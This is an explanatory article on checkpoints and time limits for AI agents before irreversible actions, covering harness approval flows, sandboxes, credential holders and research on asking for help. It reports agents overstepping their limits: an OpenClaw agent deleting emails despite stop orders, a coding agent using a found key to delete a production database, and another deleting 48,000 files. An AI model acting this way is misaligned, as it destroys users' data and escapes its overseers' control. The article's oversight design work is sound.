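# Checkpoints before irreversible or high-stakes actions by AI agents

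## How an agent is made to stop before an action

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to carry out a task set by a person, choosing each step itself. It can run commands on a computer, look up records, send email, move money or change a company's software. Most people who use agents want some oversight without having to supervise every step. A common compromise is to let the agent work freely and stop it only before certain actions, such as a payment or a deletion. This stop is called a checkpoint, and the action runs only if a reviewer, either a person or a program, allows it. A checkpoint depends on what the agent is about to do, whereas a duration cap, another common limit, depends only on how long the agent has worked.

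A language model by itself only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, a request to run one named tool with stated arguments. An ordinary program around the model, called the harness, reads the request, runs the tool and returns the result to the model. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are harnesses for programming work, and OpenClaw is one that people run on their own machines, for instance to manage email. Checkpoints are possible because the harness receives each request before it runs the tool.

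### One refund, from request to log

In an invented example, a customer writes to a shop that a kettle, order 4471, arrived cracked, and a member of staff tells the shop's agent to refund it. The agent calls tools to look up the order and then the shop's refund policy. The harness runs both calls immediately because reading this information changes nothing. Then the agent writes a call to `issue_refund` to return 385.00 euros for order 4471 to the card on file.

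The shop has marked this tool as needing approval, so the harness holds the call, saves the state of the run and shows the manager the request. The manager notices that the kettle cost 38.50 and refuses, with a note giving the price. The agent reads the note and makes a new call with the right amount. The manager approves it, the harness sends the call to the payment company, and the agent goes on to reply to the customer. The log holds one refusal and one approval, each with the manager's name, the time and the exact figures.

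### The steps of the pause

A checkpoint works only if it catches the call, and a developer can get this wrong without noticing. In Anthropic's kit for building agents, a tool call first passes through code that the developer has attached to run before every call, then through rules that forbid calls, rules that require a question, the session's permission mode, and rules that allow calls. The function in which the developer's application asks a person runs only if none of these settles the call. If the shop had put `issue_refund` on its list of allowed tools, perhaps thinking that this only switched the tool on, the 385 euros would have gone out without the manager seeing the request. The kit prints a warning for some configurations like this, but the warning doesn't block the call. Anthropic's remedy is to put the check in the code that runs before every call.

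After the harness catches the call, it saves the run. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes a pattern for developers in which the run records an interruption where the tool would have executed, and the application receives a saved state from which the same run can later continue. The wait may last seconds or much longer. *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, a guide from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, provides for approvals that take months. A run that starts over when it resumes may repeat what it has already done. When an agent has written a small program that makes several calls, Cloudflare's system reruns the program after the approval but takes the results of finished calls from a log, so that an email sent before the pause is not sent again.

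The reviewer then needs to see the full request. Cloudflare advises showing all the arguments. In the kettle example, a prompt that read "Refund order 4471?" would have hidden the only thing wrong with the call. Under Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input*, the application receives the tool's name and its full input. For a shell command (text that the computer executes), the input can include a short description supplied by the model. A reviewer who reads only the description is relying on the model to have described the command accurately.

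An approval must also apply only to that request. Otherwise an agent or an attacker could get approval for a harmless call and then run a different one. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* describes one way to prevent this. The harness records the exact command, folder, agent and session before it asks for approval, then runs the recorded command once approved. If any of these details has changed, it rejects the run. It also tries to identify the script file that a command will execute and refuses to run it if the file has changed since the approval, though OpenClaw calls this part best-effort. These checks don't detect changes outside the request. If a colleague refunds the customer by hand while the request is in the manager's queue, the approved call will issue a second refund unless the payment tool checks for the first one when it runs.

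Anthropic's kit lets a reviewer such as the manager approve a call, refuse it with a reason, suggest something else, or change the arguments and approve the changed call. Changing the arguments needs care, because the model receives the result but no notice of the change. If the manager had corrected the amount and the tool had returned only "done", the agent might still have told the customer to expect 385 euros. A refusal covers only one call, and the model may look for another way to reach its goal. That worked well with the kettle, but if the agent could also issue store credit without approval, refusing the refund would not have kept the shop's money safe.

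Someone must also decide in advance what happens when nobody answers a request for approval. OpenAI advises that the harness should "fail closed", meaning that silence counts as refusal. OpenClaw does this by default when it cannot reach anyone to ask, but its owner can set it to run the command without approval instead. For agents that work unattended, Anthropic offers a mode that automatically refuses any action the agent would otherwise have to ask about. Cloudflare's sample code for expense claims sends a reminder after four hours, escalates to a manager after a day, and abandons the request after a week.

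### Sandboxes, approved plans and logs

People often mention sandboxes together with checkpoints, but the two do different jobs. A sandbox is a set of technical limits on what the agent's commands can reach, such as which folders they can write to and whether they can use the network. OpenAI says that in Codex the sandbox sets what the agent can do, and the approval policy sets when it must ask. Actions that stay inside the sandbox need no reviewer, so people get fewer requests and are less likely to start approving them by reflex (approval fatigue). In an illustrative snapshot of Codex at work inside OpenAI, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox, which left 720 for review. But a sandbox does not check whether a permitted kind of action is correct. If it lets the agent reach the payment company, it will let through a request for 385 euros that should have been for 38.50.

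Approving a plan in advance also differs from a checkpoint. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent explores and proposes what it will do before it changes the user's files. This catches a misunderstood task early and with little effort, but the reviewer approves the plan before the arguments of the later calls exist. In the kettle example, "Look up the order, check the policy, refund the customer" is a good plan, and the wrong amount appears only after someone has approved it.

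The third method is monitoring after the fact. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes how the company logs its agents' activity so that staff can audit it. An organisation can also use logs to learn that its checkpoints are in the wrong places. Because logs don't prevent the actions they record, they may be enough when an action can be reversed, such as a payment that the bank can recall, but not when it can't, such as sending a secret to a stranger.

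### Why an instruction to ask first is not a checkpoint

The easiest way to make an agent ask before acting is to tell it to. In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, had an OpenClaw agent look through an email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, with the instruction "don't action until I tell you to". By Yue's account, reproduced in Willison (2026), this had worked well on a small test inbox. The real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the harness condenses earlier conversation to make room for more. The instruction was lost in the process, and the agent began deleting emails. From a phone, Yue sent a question and then three orders to stop within about three minutes, but the commands kept running. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* adds that the deletions ended only when Yue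 killed the processes on the computer itself, and that the agent afterwards admitted of the rule, "I violated it." The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that hundreds of emails were lost.

The instruction and the orders to stop were both only text for the model to read, and nothing outside the model blocked the delete commands. OpenClaw's documentation for a later release includes a setting that makes the harness require approval before every command. With that setting, the deletions would still have needed approval even if the agent had lost the instruction. According to Anthropic, permission rules in Claude Code are likewise "enforced by Claude Code, not by the model", so instructions in a prompt affect what the model attempts but not what the harness permits.

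*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) systematically tests how well instructions alone restrain agents. Its 286 tasks are based on 44 documented cases of agents overstepping what their users had authorised. In one, the user asks for help with a programming error and lets the agent consult a forum; the agent posts the user's private code there, under the user's name, and then reports the correct fix. Every task left the forbidden action possible, and a simulated user was available to answer questions and refused anything out of bounds. Four models were tested, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three harnesses, for a total of 6,864 runs. In 19.2% of runs, the agent did something its user had not authorised. The rate ranged from 10.5% for the best combination of model, effort and harness to 26.6% for the worst.

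Zhang and colleagues go too far when they infer that a user who delegates five tasks can expect one to go beyond the authorisation. Every task contains some pressure to overstep, and 118 of the 286 contain material planted by an attacker, so the figure measures how agents behave under such pressure, not how often ordinary work goes wrong. The runs were also short, at most 35 turns, and longer ones might go better or worse. The study does weaken two common hopes about well-instructed agents, that more reasoning will keep them within their authorisation and that they will hold back when the forbidden action would do direct harm. More reasoning made no difference overall (19.3% overstepped at low effort, 19.1% at high). In matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs with direct harm and 20.8% without, a gap that could be chance.

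Agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs in which they consulted the simulated user before finishing the task, compared with 21.6% of the runs in which they did not. This correlation may only mean that agents ask more when they are already being careful. The 14.0% rate is still high. In those runs, the agent may have asked about another matter or gone ahead regardless, and nothing in the set-up would have stopped it. *DelegationBench* (2026), which also tests when agents check with their users, found that models ask less often when acting than their own judgments suggest they should.

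### Where to enforce the pause

If the model cannot enforce the pause, something else must, usually the harness. The harness handles every tool the agent uses, including those that work on local files, and can show the reviewer the conversation. It is less reliable with tools that can do almost anything, especially the shell, because a rule that checks a command's text can miss the command's real effect. Anthropic warns, for example, that a rule blocking Claude's file tools from a folder does not stop a script that Claude runs from writing there. Blocking such writes requires operating system limits, which apply whatever the command tries to do, as the University of Vermont notes in its guidance on Claude Code.

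The service that receives the call can also pause it. Many agents reach outside services through the Model Context Protocol (2026), or MCP, a shared standard under which a person "SHOULD" be able to deny any tool call. In standards, "SHOULD" marks a recommendation, so a payment company cannot assume that anyone at the shop has reviewed the call. But it can answer the call with its own request, for instance by sending the user to a web page to authorise the payment. An organisation that does not control the service can put a gateway in front of it, such as Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway*, which intercepts all MCP traffic between agents and tools and applies the organisation's policy to it.

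A third way to stop an agent is to withhold the credential, meaning the password or key that the action requires. A separate program keeps the key and uses it only for calls that a reviewer has approved. OpenAI's guidance offers some support for this approach, advising developers to enforce identity boundaries independently of the review. This works only if the agent cannot find a copy of the key elsewhere, such as in a settings file.

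| What happens | Pause in the harness | Pause at the payment company | Pause at the key holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent calls the refund tool | Held | Held | Held |
| The agent runs a script that contacts the payment company directly | Held only if a rule catches the command | Held | Held, if there is no other copy of the key |
| Another agent, in a different harness, refunds from the same account | Not held | Held | Held, if it must use the same key holder |
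| The agent deletes the shop's order files from its own computer | Held, if a rule catches the command | Not held | Not held |

Pauses further from the agent are harder to bypass, but less information is available at those points. The payment company has an amount and an account number, but only the shop's harness has the customer's message and the price of the kettle. For a refund, it therefore makes sense for the harness to ask the manager for approval, and for the key holder to refuse any payment that arrives without that approval.

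## Choosing between a time limit and a checkpoint

A time limit is the simplest limit to put on an agent. The harness stops the agent after, say, 30 minutes, whatever it is doing. A person then reviews the work and decides whether the agent may continue. A time limit doesn't need a list of dangerous actions, so the same setting works for an agent that writes code and one that answers customers.

The drawback of a time limit is that 30 minutes of an agent's work may contain nothing worth stopping for, or one call that deletes a company's records. The case for checkpoints is roughly that serious harm happens through actions that a program can recognise before they run, such as deletions or payments, that these actions are rare, and that the harm can come long before any reasonable time limit. A few pauses in the right places can therefore give much of the protection of constant supervision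 for a fraction of the effort. There are objections to every step of this argument, and two incidents from 2026 illustrate most of them.

### Nine seconds and 103 seconds

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026 a programming agent deleted the company's production database, the live one its customers depend on. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* gives the founder's account. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging (a test copy of the system) when it ran into a credential mismatch. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. It looked for a key, found one in an unrelated file, and sent Railway a single command. Railway's programming interface did not require confirmation.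 The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the volume's backups.

Crane had created the key to add and remove web domains, without knowing that it could also delete volumes. He says Railway offered no narrower kind. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that narrower keys existed, but concedes that the process for creating a key did not make clear which kind to pick. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, while its customers pieced together bookings from payment records and emails as people arrived to collect cars. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. It eventually recovered the data, two days after the deletion according to Mallett (2026) in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*.

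The only evidence for the September case is one developer's account, in a Reddit post that is no longer online. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that Claude Code deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the developer had given the agent eleven repair jobs on software for analysing stock options, and told it to work on copies and leave the originals alone. Ten went well. The last was to rebuild a test environment containing 614 Windows junctions, which are pointers to folders elsewhere, in this case to the live files. During the clean-up, the agent followed the pointers and deleted about 55,550 files, of which some 7,300 were meant to be deleted. The project also lost the past versions of files stored in its Git repository.

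Suppose a 30-minute cap had been running in both cases and each deletion had begun at a random moment in the half hour. The cap would have had a 0.5% chance (9 in 1,800) of expiring during the nine-second deletion and just under a 6% chance of expiring during the 103-second one. If it had expired during the longer deletion, on average half of the files would already have been gone. At PocketOS, even a cap that expired during the deletion might not have stopped it, because Railway's servers, not the agent, carried out the deletion once they received the command. A useful cap would have to be only seconds long.

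A time limit could also end the run before the agent reaches the fatal step. But if the report looks fine, as it would have after ten successful jobs out of eleven, the person reading it tells the agent to carry on, and the agent takes the fatal step in the next half hour.

The two incidents show that harm can be complete before a time limit or a person watching can stop it, which is enough to count against relying on a time limit. They don't show that harm comes early in a run. The nine seconds and the 103 seconds measure the deletions, not the time since the agent started work, and the lost files were deleted in the last job of the series. Harm in the first minute is still possible, because an agent that holds a powerful key can use it in its first call.

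### Whether the dangerous action is recognisable

The PocketOS agent sent a command containing `volumeDelete`. A checkpoint at Railway would certainly have caught it, regardless of who sent it or with what tool. A checkpoint in the harness would have had to parse the shell command and identify what `volumeDelete` does at Railway. It could also have caught the agent earlier, when the agent took a key from a file unrelated to its task, because the list of actions that trigger a checkpoint can include using a credential.

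The deletion of 48,000 files is a harder case for checkpoints. According to *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, the agent did the damage with a clean-up script it had written itself. A checkpoint on scripts that delete files would have stopped it, but the developer would then have seen a request to clear out a test environment, which was the agent's task. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* traces the loss to the agent treating the junctions as ordinary folders, and a reviewer could easily have missed the difference too. The developer might have noticed the mistake if the request had stated how many files would be deleted and where they were, because 55,550 is far more than 7,300. To produce that number, the harness would have had to follow the junctions as the script did, in a trial run that deleted nothing.

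Other harms come from actions that nobody would think to list. An agent can write a wrong figure into a report that a company later relies on, or build up a large loss through small steps that are each allowed. Listed actions are also getting harder to recognise as tools become more general. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, classified 177,436 publicly available agent tools and found a shift towards general-purpose ones, such as those that let an agent operate a browser or a whole computer. The harness can identify a refund from a call to `issue_refund`, but not from a click at certain screen coordinates that issues the same refund.

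Many of the worst harms, though not all harms, therefore pass through an action that a checkpoint can recognise, provided the checkpoint is placed where the action has a clear name.

### How rare such actions are

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides the most direct evidence. The company randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which outside developers use to access its models, and had Claude judge each call in context. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of all calls, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or an approval requirement.

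The 73% figure for human involvement is best read as an upper limit. The researchers checked Claude's labels by hand and found that its "nobody involved" labels were nearly always right, but that it sometimes labeled a person as involved when nobody was. So at least 27% of calls ran unattended. The figures also don't show how many of the irreversible calls were unattended. Irreversible calls made up only 0.8% of the total, so all of them could fall within the unattended 27%.

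The 0.8% figure is also uncertain. Privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting most of the underlying data, so the figure depends on a model's judgment of what can be undone. Some calls came from tests in which nothing real was at stake, and Anthropic could not separate these out. Claude also judged each call on its own. A call that reads a key from a settings file looks harmless by itself, but at PocketOS such a call made the deletion possible.

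The sampling matters more for anyone setting up a checkpoint. Anthropic sampled calls, not agents, so a coding agent that edits files hundreds of times in a session counts far more than an agent that finishes a job in five calls. Software engineering made up nearly half of the sample, but coding alone doesn't explain the low rate of irreversible calls. Even if none of the coding calls were irreversible, the rate among the rest would average only about 1.6%. But an average over thousands of customers can hide large differences. In the kettle example, most of the shop agent's roughly five calls were candidates for a pause, since two were refund requests and one was a message to a customer.

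Stein's study found that the share of tool use that went to "action" tools, which change something outside the model, rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026. This is compatible with irreversible calls being rare, because editing a file counts as an action and the file can usually be restored. Stein also estimated use from downloads, which don't show how often an agent calls a tool once someone has installed it. Most of the action tools belonged to occupations whose decisions are rated as having medium consequences in a US government database of jobs. The important exception is financial transactions, where Stein found fast growth in tools that could do serious harm. Irreversible calls are therefore probably rare in the average deployment today, but there is less reason to expect them to stay rare, and no reason to expect them to be rare for a particular agent that moves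 money or writes to strangers.

### Eight pauses in a thousand calls

At the average rate of 0.8%, an agent that makes 1,000 calls in a run makes eight irreversible ones. A checkpoint that stops only those calls would take eight minutes of the reviewer's time, at a minute per decision. Approving all 1,000 calls at ten seconds each would take almost three hours.

If the same run has a 30-minute cap instead, and calls take five seconds on average, the run lasts 83 minutes and the cap interrupts it twice, at times unrelated to what the agent is about to do. The chance that the next call after an interruption is irreversible is again 0.8%, so two interruptions give a person about a 1.6% chance of seeing even one of the eight irreversible calls before it runs. The cap takes less of the reviewer's time than the checkpoint, but nearly all of that time goes to reversible calls.

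Eight pauses is an optimistic estimate, because no rule identifies irreversible calls perfectly. If the checkpoint also stops 5% of the 992 harmless calls, it adds about 50 pauses, and only about one pause in seven is for an irreversible call. Most of the irreversible calls will be legitimate emails and payments. Reviewing so many legitimate requests can cause approval fatigue. In an experiment that Anthropic commissioned, paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they were shown.

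Claude Code's original default was much further from 0.8%, since it asked users to approve each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these prompts, and that 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off entirely. These newer figures don't update the 0.8%, but they show what happens when pauses are frequent and badly placed. Claude Code now sends calls to an approval classifier, a model that approves or refuses actions in the user's place. At the payroll company Gusto, which uses it, about 10% of sessions included at least one refusal. That is much closer to a few well-placed pauses, although the refusal rate doesn't measure how many dangerous calls got through.

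Anthropic draws a stronger conclusion from its February study, arguing that it is too early for regulators to require a person to approve every action. New users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions behind them do so in more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupt rises from 5% to around 9%. Anthropic takes this to mean that experienced users still oversee the agent, but do so by watching and stepping in. It may be partly right, though it acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction. Stepping in also has the same weakness as a time limit, since a deletion that takes nine seconds is over before anyone interrupts it. Anthropic's argument is a reason not to require approval for every action, but it doesn't apply to the few actions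 that leave no time to intervene.

### Asking for help, in theory

A checkpoint and a time limit are both rules about when an agent must turn to a person. A group at the University of California, Berkeley, has studied that question mathematically for agents that learn as they go and can ask a "mentor" what to do.

The "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) is a simple example of this difficulty. An agent has two possible actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing the agent has seen so far indicates which is which. It could find out by trying one, but it could not then undo the choice. Most learning theory avoids this problem by assuming that an agent can recover from any mistake, for instance because the experimenter resets it. An agent with access to a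 live database cannot rely on that assumption, so it needs either prior knowledge or help.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, set up the mathematics for the case where the only aim is to avoid catastrophe, by which they mean any irreparable harm. In each round *t* the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks the mentor. The round's payoff, μ_t, is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The chance of getting through all *T* rounds is the product of these:

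μ_1 × μ_2 × … × μ_T

Small risks compound over many calls. An agent that is 99.9% safe on every call has a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 calls without a catastrophe. To have a 99% chance of completing the run safely, it has to be about 99.999% safe on each call.

The agent's "regret" is the mentor's product minus the agent's own, which measures how much more likely the mentor would have been to get through the same situations safely. Ordinary learning theory requires only that the *average* loss per round shrink towards zero, which allows any number of disasters as long as they become less frequent. Plaut and colleagues require the *total* gap to shrink to zero as the number of rounds grows.

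The paper's first theorem shows that, in general, an agent whose rate of asking falls towards zero is almost bound to fail in the worst case, even when the mentor could avoid catastrophe with certainty. Suppose, for example, that an agent faces 1,000 situations so varied that knowing what is safe in one is little help in the next. It asks about a handful and guesses in the others. If half of its guesses are wrong and each wrong guess carries a 1% risk of catastrophe, its chance of surviving about 500 wrong guesses is 0.99 to the power of 500, which is less than 1%.

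The positive theorem gives two conditions under which the agent's rate of asking and its regret can both fall to zero. The first is "local generalisation". If the mentor has shown the agent a safe action in one situation, that action must be nearly as safe in a similar situation, with the loss of safety growing at most in proportion to the distance between the two. This lets the agent apply what it has learned to new situations. The second is that the mentor follows a rule from a known class that is simple enough to learn.

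How simple the class of possible mentor rules must be depends on how the situations are chosen. If an opponent can pick each situation exactly, the class needs a finite Littlestone dimension, which is roughly the largest number of mistakes the opponent can force on the best possible learner before the learner works out the rule. Even very simple classes can fail this condition. For example, if the mentor allows refunds up to a fixed amount that the agent doesn't know, the opponent can keep proposing amounts closer and closer to the cut-off and force mistakes without end. If the situations instead come from distributions that are not too concentrated anywhere, the class only needs a finite VC dimension, another measure of complexity. This is a weaker condition, and the class of refund rules meets it.

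The 2025 paper extends the result to agents that must also do useful work, in an environment where their actions affect later situations and nobody resets them. The agent follows a default strategy and asks a mentor for help in unfamiliar situations. Under similar assumptions, its average reward approaches the mentor's while it asks for help less and less often. Plaut and colleagues believe this may be the first proof that an agent can become self-sufficient in an unknown, high-stakes environment without resets.

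The result is striking, but it may take a very long run before "ever rarer" applies. Leaving out constants, the bound on the total shortfall grows as *T* to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2), where *n* is how many numbers it takes to describe a situation. With one number and a million steps, the bound is about 32,000. With ten numbers it is about 530,000, or more than half a unit of reward per step, and an agent's working environment takes far more than ten numbers to describe. The bound covers the worst case, and a real agent might do much better, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that within any run that matters to a shop.

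In the theory behind these results, the agent asks because a *situation* is unfamiliar, whereas a checkpoint stops it because an *action* is of a certain type. So in the theory, an agent that has made a thousand similar payments would have no reason to ask about the next one, however large, but would ask about reading an odd file that could do no harm. The theorems also don't settle whether a checkpoint on a fixed 0.8% of calls is safe. Such a checkpoint asks at a steady rate, so the negative result doesn't show that it is unsafe, but the positive result doesn't cover it either, since the checkpoint doesn't ask because of unfamiliarity.

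The mentor is also idealised, in that it always answers and follows one fixed policy. It need not be perfect, but the agent is only guaranteed to do nearly as well as the mentor. If the mentor's choices lead to catastrophe one time in ten, the agent's may too. A practical safety claim therefore depends on a mentor more reliable than a tired manager with a queue of requests.

Local generalisation is also doubtful for tool calls. The commands to delete a test volume and a live one may differ by only a few characters in an identifier. According to its own later account, the PocketOS agent guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. The theorem helps only if the two situations can be described in a way that puts them far apart, and if the agent detects that distance before it acts.

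The closest thing to this in current products is an agent that stops on its own. In Anthropic's February study, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. About 11% of its stops were to get approval or confirmation before an action. Its stopping is therefore somewhat sensitive to difficulty, but Anthropic adds that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments. Like an instruction to ask first, an agent's own decision to stop cannot replace a checkpoint.

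### What a time limit is good for

Duration caps are still useful because they don't depend on anyone having foreseen the harm. A cap stops an agent that has misunderstood its task and is building the wrong thing through a long series of permitted edits, or one that keeps retrying a failed step all night at the owner's expense. It also brings a person back to review all the work, and that person can notice a kind of damage nobody had thought to list.

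The reasons people interrupt Claude Code give a rough idea of how common this is. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. A list of dangerous actions would catch few of these cases, because in most of them Claude was taking ordinary steps in the wrong direction, or too many of them.

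Most runs end before reaching any normal time limit. The February study measured turns in Claude Code, where a turn lasts from the moment Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn was about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then declined somewhat from the middle of that month. A 30-minute limit would have stopped fewer than one turn in a thousand at the start of that period and more than one in a thousand at its peak. These figures cover interactive sessions, mostly in programming. Later in 2026, Anthropic was recommending its models for tasks of several hours, and the robotics company Nuro was running research agents overnight. Runs like those are more likely to reach a time limit.

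Minutes are a poor unit for limiting an agent's work because agents can run at different speeds. Anthropic sells a fast mode in which a model produces output 2.5 times as quickly, so an agent can do up to two and a half times as much work in the same half hour. An agent that splits its task among ten subagents running in parallel can get through five hours of work in 30 minutes. A limit on the number of calls, or on the money spent on the model, does not allow more work when the agent gets faster. Whatever the unit, the harness should let the agent finish or reverse a step already under way, since stopping halfway through moving a database can itself do damage.

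Whether to use one limit or both depends mostly on what the agent can reach and how long it runs. An agent that can only read and summarise, and can't send what it reads to anyone, has no action worth a checkpoint, so a cap on its spending is enough. The shop's support agent finishes each job in a few calls, so a cap would guard only against a runaway loop, and the checkpoint on refunds provides nearly all of the protection. An agent that programs overnight with access to live systems needs both. In a long-running session inside Anthropic, Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (the units in which a cluster of computers runs its programs) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress on hundreds of GPUs. Anthropic's approval classifier flagged the commands before they ran. A cap might have ended that session earlier, or it might have taken effect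 an hour too late, and only a check on the commands themselves was sure to happen before they ran.

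## Deciding which actions need a checkpoint

A harness can't act on an instruction to stop "anything dangerous", so someone has to write a list of actions. It is better to base that list on the reasons for pausing than on obvious categories such as payments, deletions and emails. Those categories would make the kettle shop's agent pause before every routine reply to a customer, but would let it read the password to the shop's bank account. There are four reasons for pausing, and any one of them can apply to an action without the others.

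### Four reasons to pause

One reason for a checkpoint is that nobody can undo the action. Suppose the manager tells the agent to clear out old product photos, and it erases the only picture of a kettle that the shop stopped selling years ago. The picture cannot be recovered, but it was worth almost nothing, it belonged to the shop, and the manager had asked for the clear-out.

High stakes are another reason for a checkpoint, even when the action can be undone. If the manager asks the agent to move all of the shop's cash, 200,000 euros, from its current account to its savings account, the agent can move the money back a minute later. But if the transfer is a mistake and nobody notices, the current account will be empty when the rent is due.

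An action may also affect people who did not agree to it. For example, a manager might tell an agent to swap two employees' shifts for next month. The swap is minor, easy to reverse and within the manager's authority, but neither employee has agreed to it.

Finally, the action may be unauthorised. The manager asks for a spelling correction in the draft page for a kettle, and the agent also rewrites the draft page for a toaster. This does no harm, because the old text is still in the version history and no customer has seen the new text, but the manager authorised only the spelling correction.

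A pause before an irreversible action is the last chance to find a mistake. Before a large but reversible action, an alert that reaches someone within minutes may work as well as a pause. The two employees are the people to ask, and the manager's approval doesn't substitute for theirs. A reviewer who has no authority over the toaster page can't authorise the rewrite, however carefully they check the text.

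Some mistakes are irreversible but minor, while others are easy to correct but potentially serious. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes a test of Operator, an early agent that used a web browser on a person's behalf. Without its safeguards, Operator made 13 mistakes on 100 typical requests. People could reverse eight of them within minutes. OpenAI classed the other five as "irreversible or possibly severe": an email to the wrong person, two bulk removals of email labels, a medication reminder with the wrong date, and a wrong item in a food order. The food order can't be undone after delivery, though the loss is only one meal. Correcting the reminder takes seconds, but the user may miss a dose before anyone notices the error.

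### Five kinds of action

Payments go wrong when the agent pays the wrong amount or the wrong party, pays twice, or buys something nobody wanted. How much can be recovered depends largely on the payment method and the recipient. A shop that refunds too much, as with the 385 euros for the kettle, has to rely on the customer's honesty or pursue the excess as a debt. A cardholder can dispute a card purchase with the bank. A transfer to a stranger's account is much harder to recover, and a cryptocurrency payment can be recovered only if the recipient sends it back. A threshold on the amount is therefore not enough, because a payment of 50 euros to an account the shop has never paid before may need a checkpoint more than a payment of 5,000 euros to its regular supplier.

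Deletions go wrong when the agent deletes the wrong thing, or deletes much more than it should. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) includes a case in which an agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's entire home folder, because the shell reads that character as the folder's name. Recovery usually requires a version history or backup that is recent and survives the deletion. PocketOS had no such copy to hand. Whether a deletion needs a checkpoint often depends on the environment, since a command that is harmless on a test copy can close a business when it runs on the live database. It also depends on the number of files. A rule about deletions should also cover overwriting, since a file that the agent has emptied is as lost as one it has deleted.

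A message can reach the wrong person, reveal something private or make a promise. Some email services delay sending for a few seconds so that the sender can cancel. After that, the sender can only correct or apologise. A promise may also bind the organisation. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), warns that an action is harder to reverse once it has led to a contract or a sale. The details to check are whether the recipient is outside the organisation, how many recipients there are, and whether the message includes an attachment or a commitment.

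Deployment means putting a new version of a program into use. If the new version is faulty, engineers can often return to the old one within minutes, but they can't recall the emails the faulty version sent or the customer data it exposed. Changes to the structure of a database are especially hard to reverse because the old version may be unable to read the new data. A deployment to a test system rarely needs a checkpoint. The need is greater when a deployment reaches all users at once than when it starts with 1% of them.

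Using a credential may do no harm in itself, but it determines how much harm the agent's next call can do. The owner can cancel and replace a misused key, which prevents further use but doesn't undo what the agent has already done with it. Whether a checkpoint is needed depends on what the key permits and whether the user supplied it for this task. In the PocketOS case, the key permitted too much and the user had not supplied it for the agent's task.

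The shop might turn these details into the following settings.

| Action | Runs without asking | Pauses |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | A refund up to the price of the order, to the card that paid for it | Any larger refund, or a payment to a new account |
| Deletion | Files that the agent created during this task | Live records, or anything without a separate recent backup |
| Message | A routine reply to the customer who wrote | A new recipient, an attachment, or a promise of money |
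| Deployment | A change to the test site | A change to the live site or to the structure of its database |
| Credential | A key issued for this task | Any key that the agent found for itself |

With these settings, the manager would still have seen the request for 385 euros, but the corrected refund of 38.50 would have gone out without a pause.

### How often damage to files is permanent

Zhong's group collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026 to test the assumption, which people often make, that work on files is safe because files have backups. Most of the reports (205) were complaints on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. The others came from social media, product forums, blogs and a US database of security flaws. The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had asked for the destructive action.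 Confirmed harm is described in 158 reports, a demonstrated attack in 49, and a weakness with no demonstrated effect in 83. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand to develop their categories, then had an AI agent label all 290 and reviewed its work.

In the 207 reports of incidents and demonstrated attacks, the most common harm was bad writes (44%), such as an agent replacing working code with placeholders. Deletions made up 39% and leaked secrets 17%. In 42% of the reports, the harm reached beyond the project folder the agent was working in.

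Of the cases with a known outcome, 40% involved permanent loss. The user lost everything affected in 23% of cases and part of it in 17%, such as recent work not yet saved to the version history. Recovery was easy in 31% of cases and took substantial effort in 29%. Among users whose reaction was known, 83% noticed the harm immediately, so late discovery probably doesn't explain most of the permanent losses.

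The 40% probably overstates the chance that a bad file action will be permanent, because people seldom complain publicly about an edit that they reversed in ten seconds. The study also can't show how often agents make such mistakes, since nobody counted the file actions that went well. It does show that a checkpoint policy should not exempt every file action on the assumption that a backup exists.

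### When reading is worse than writing

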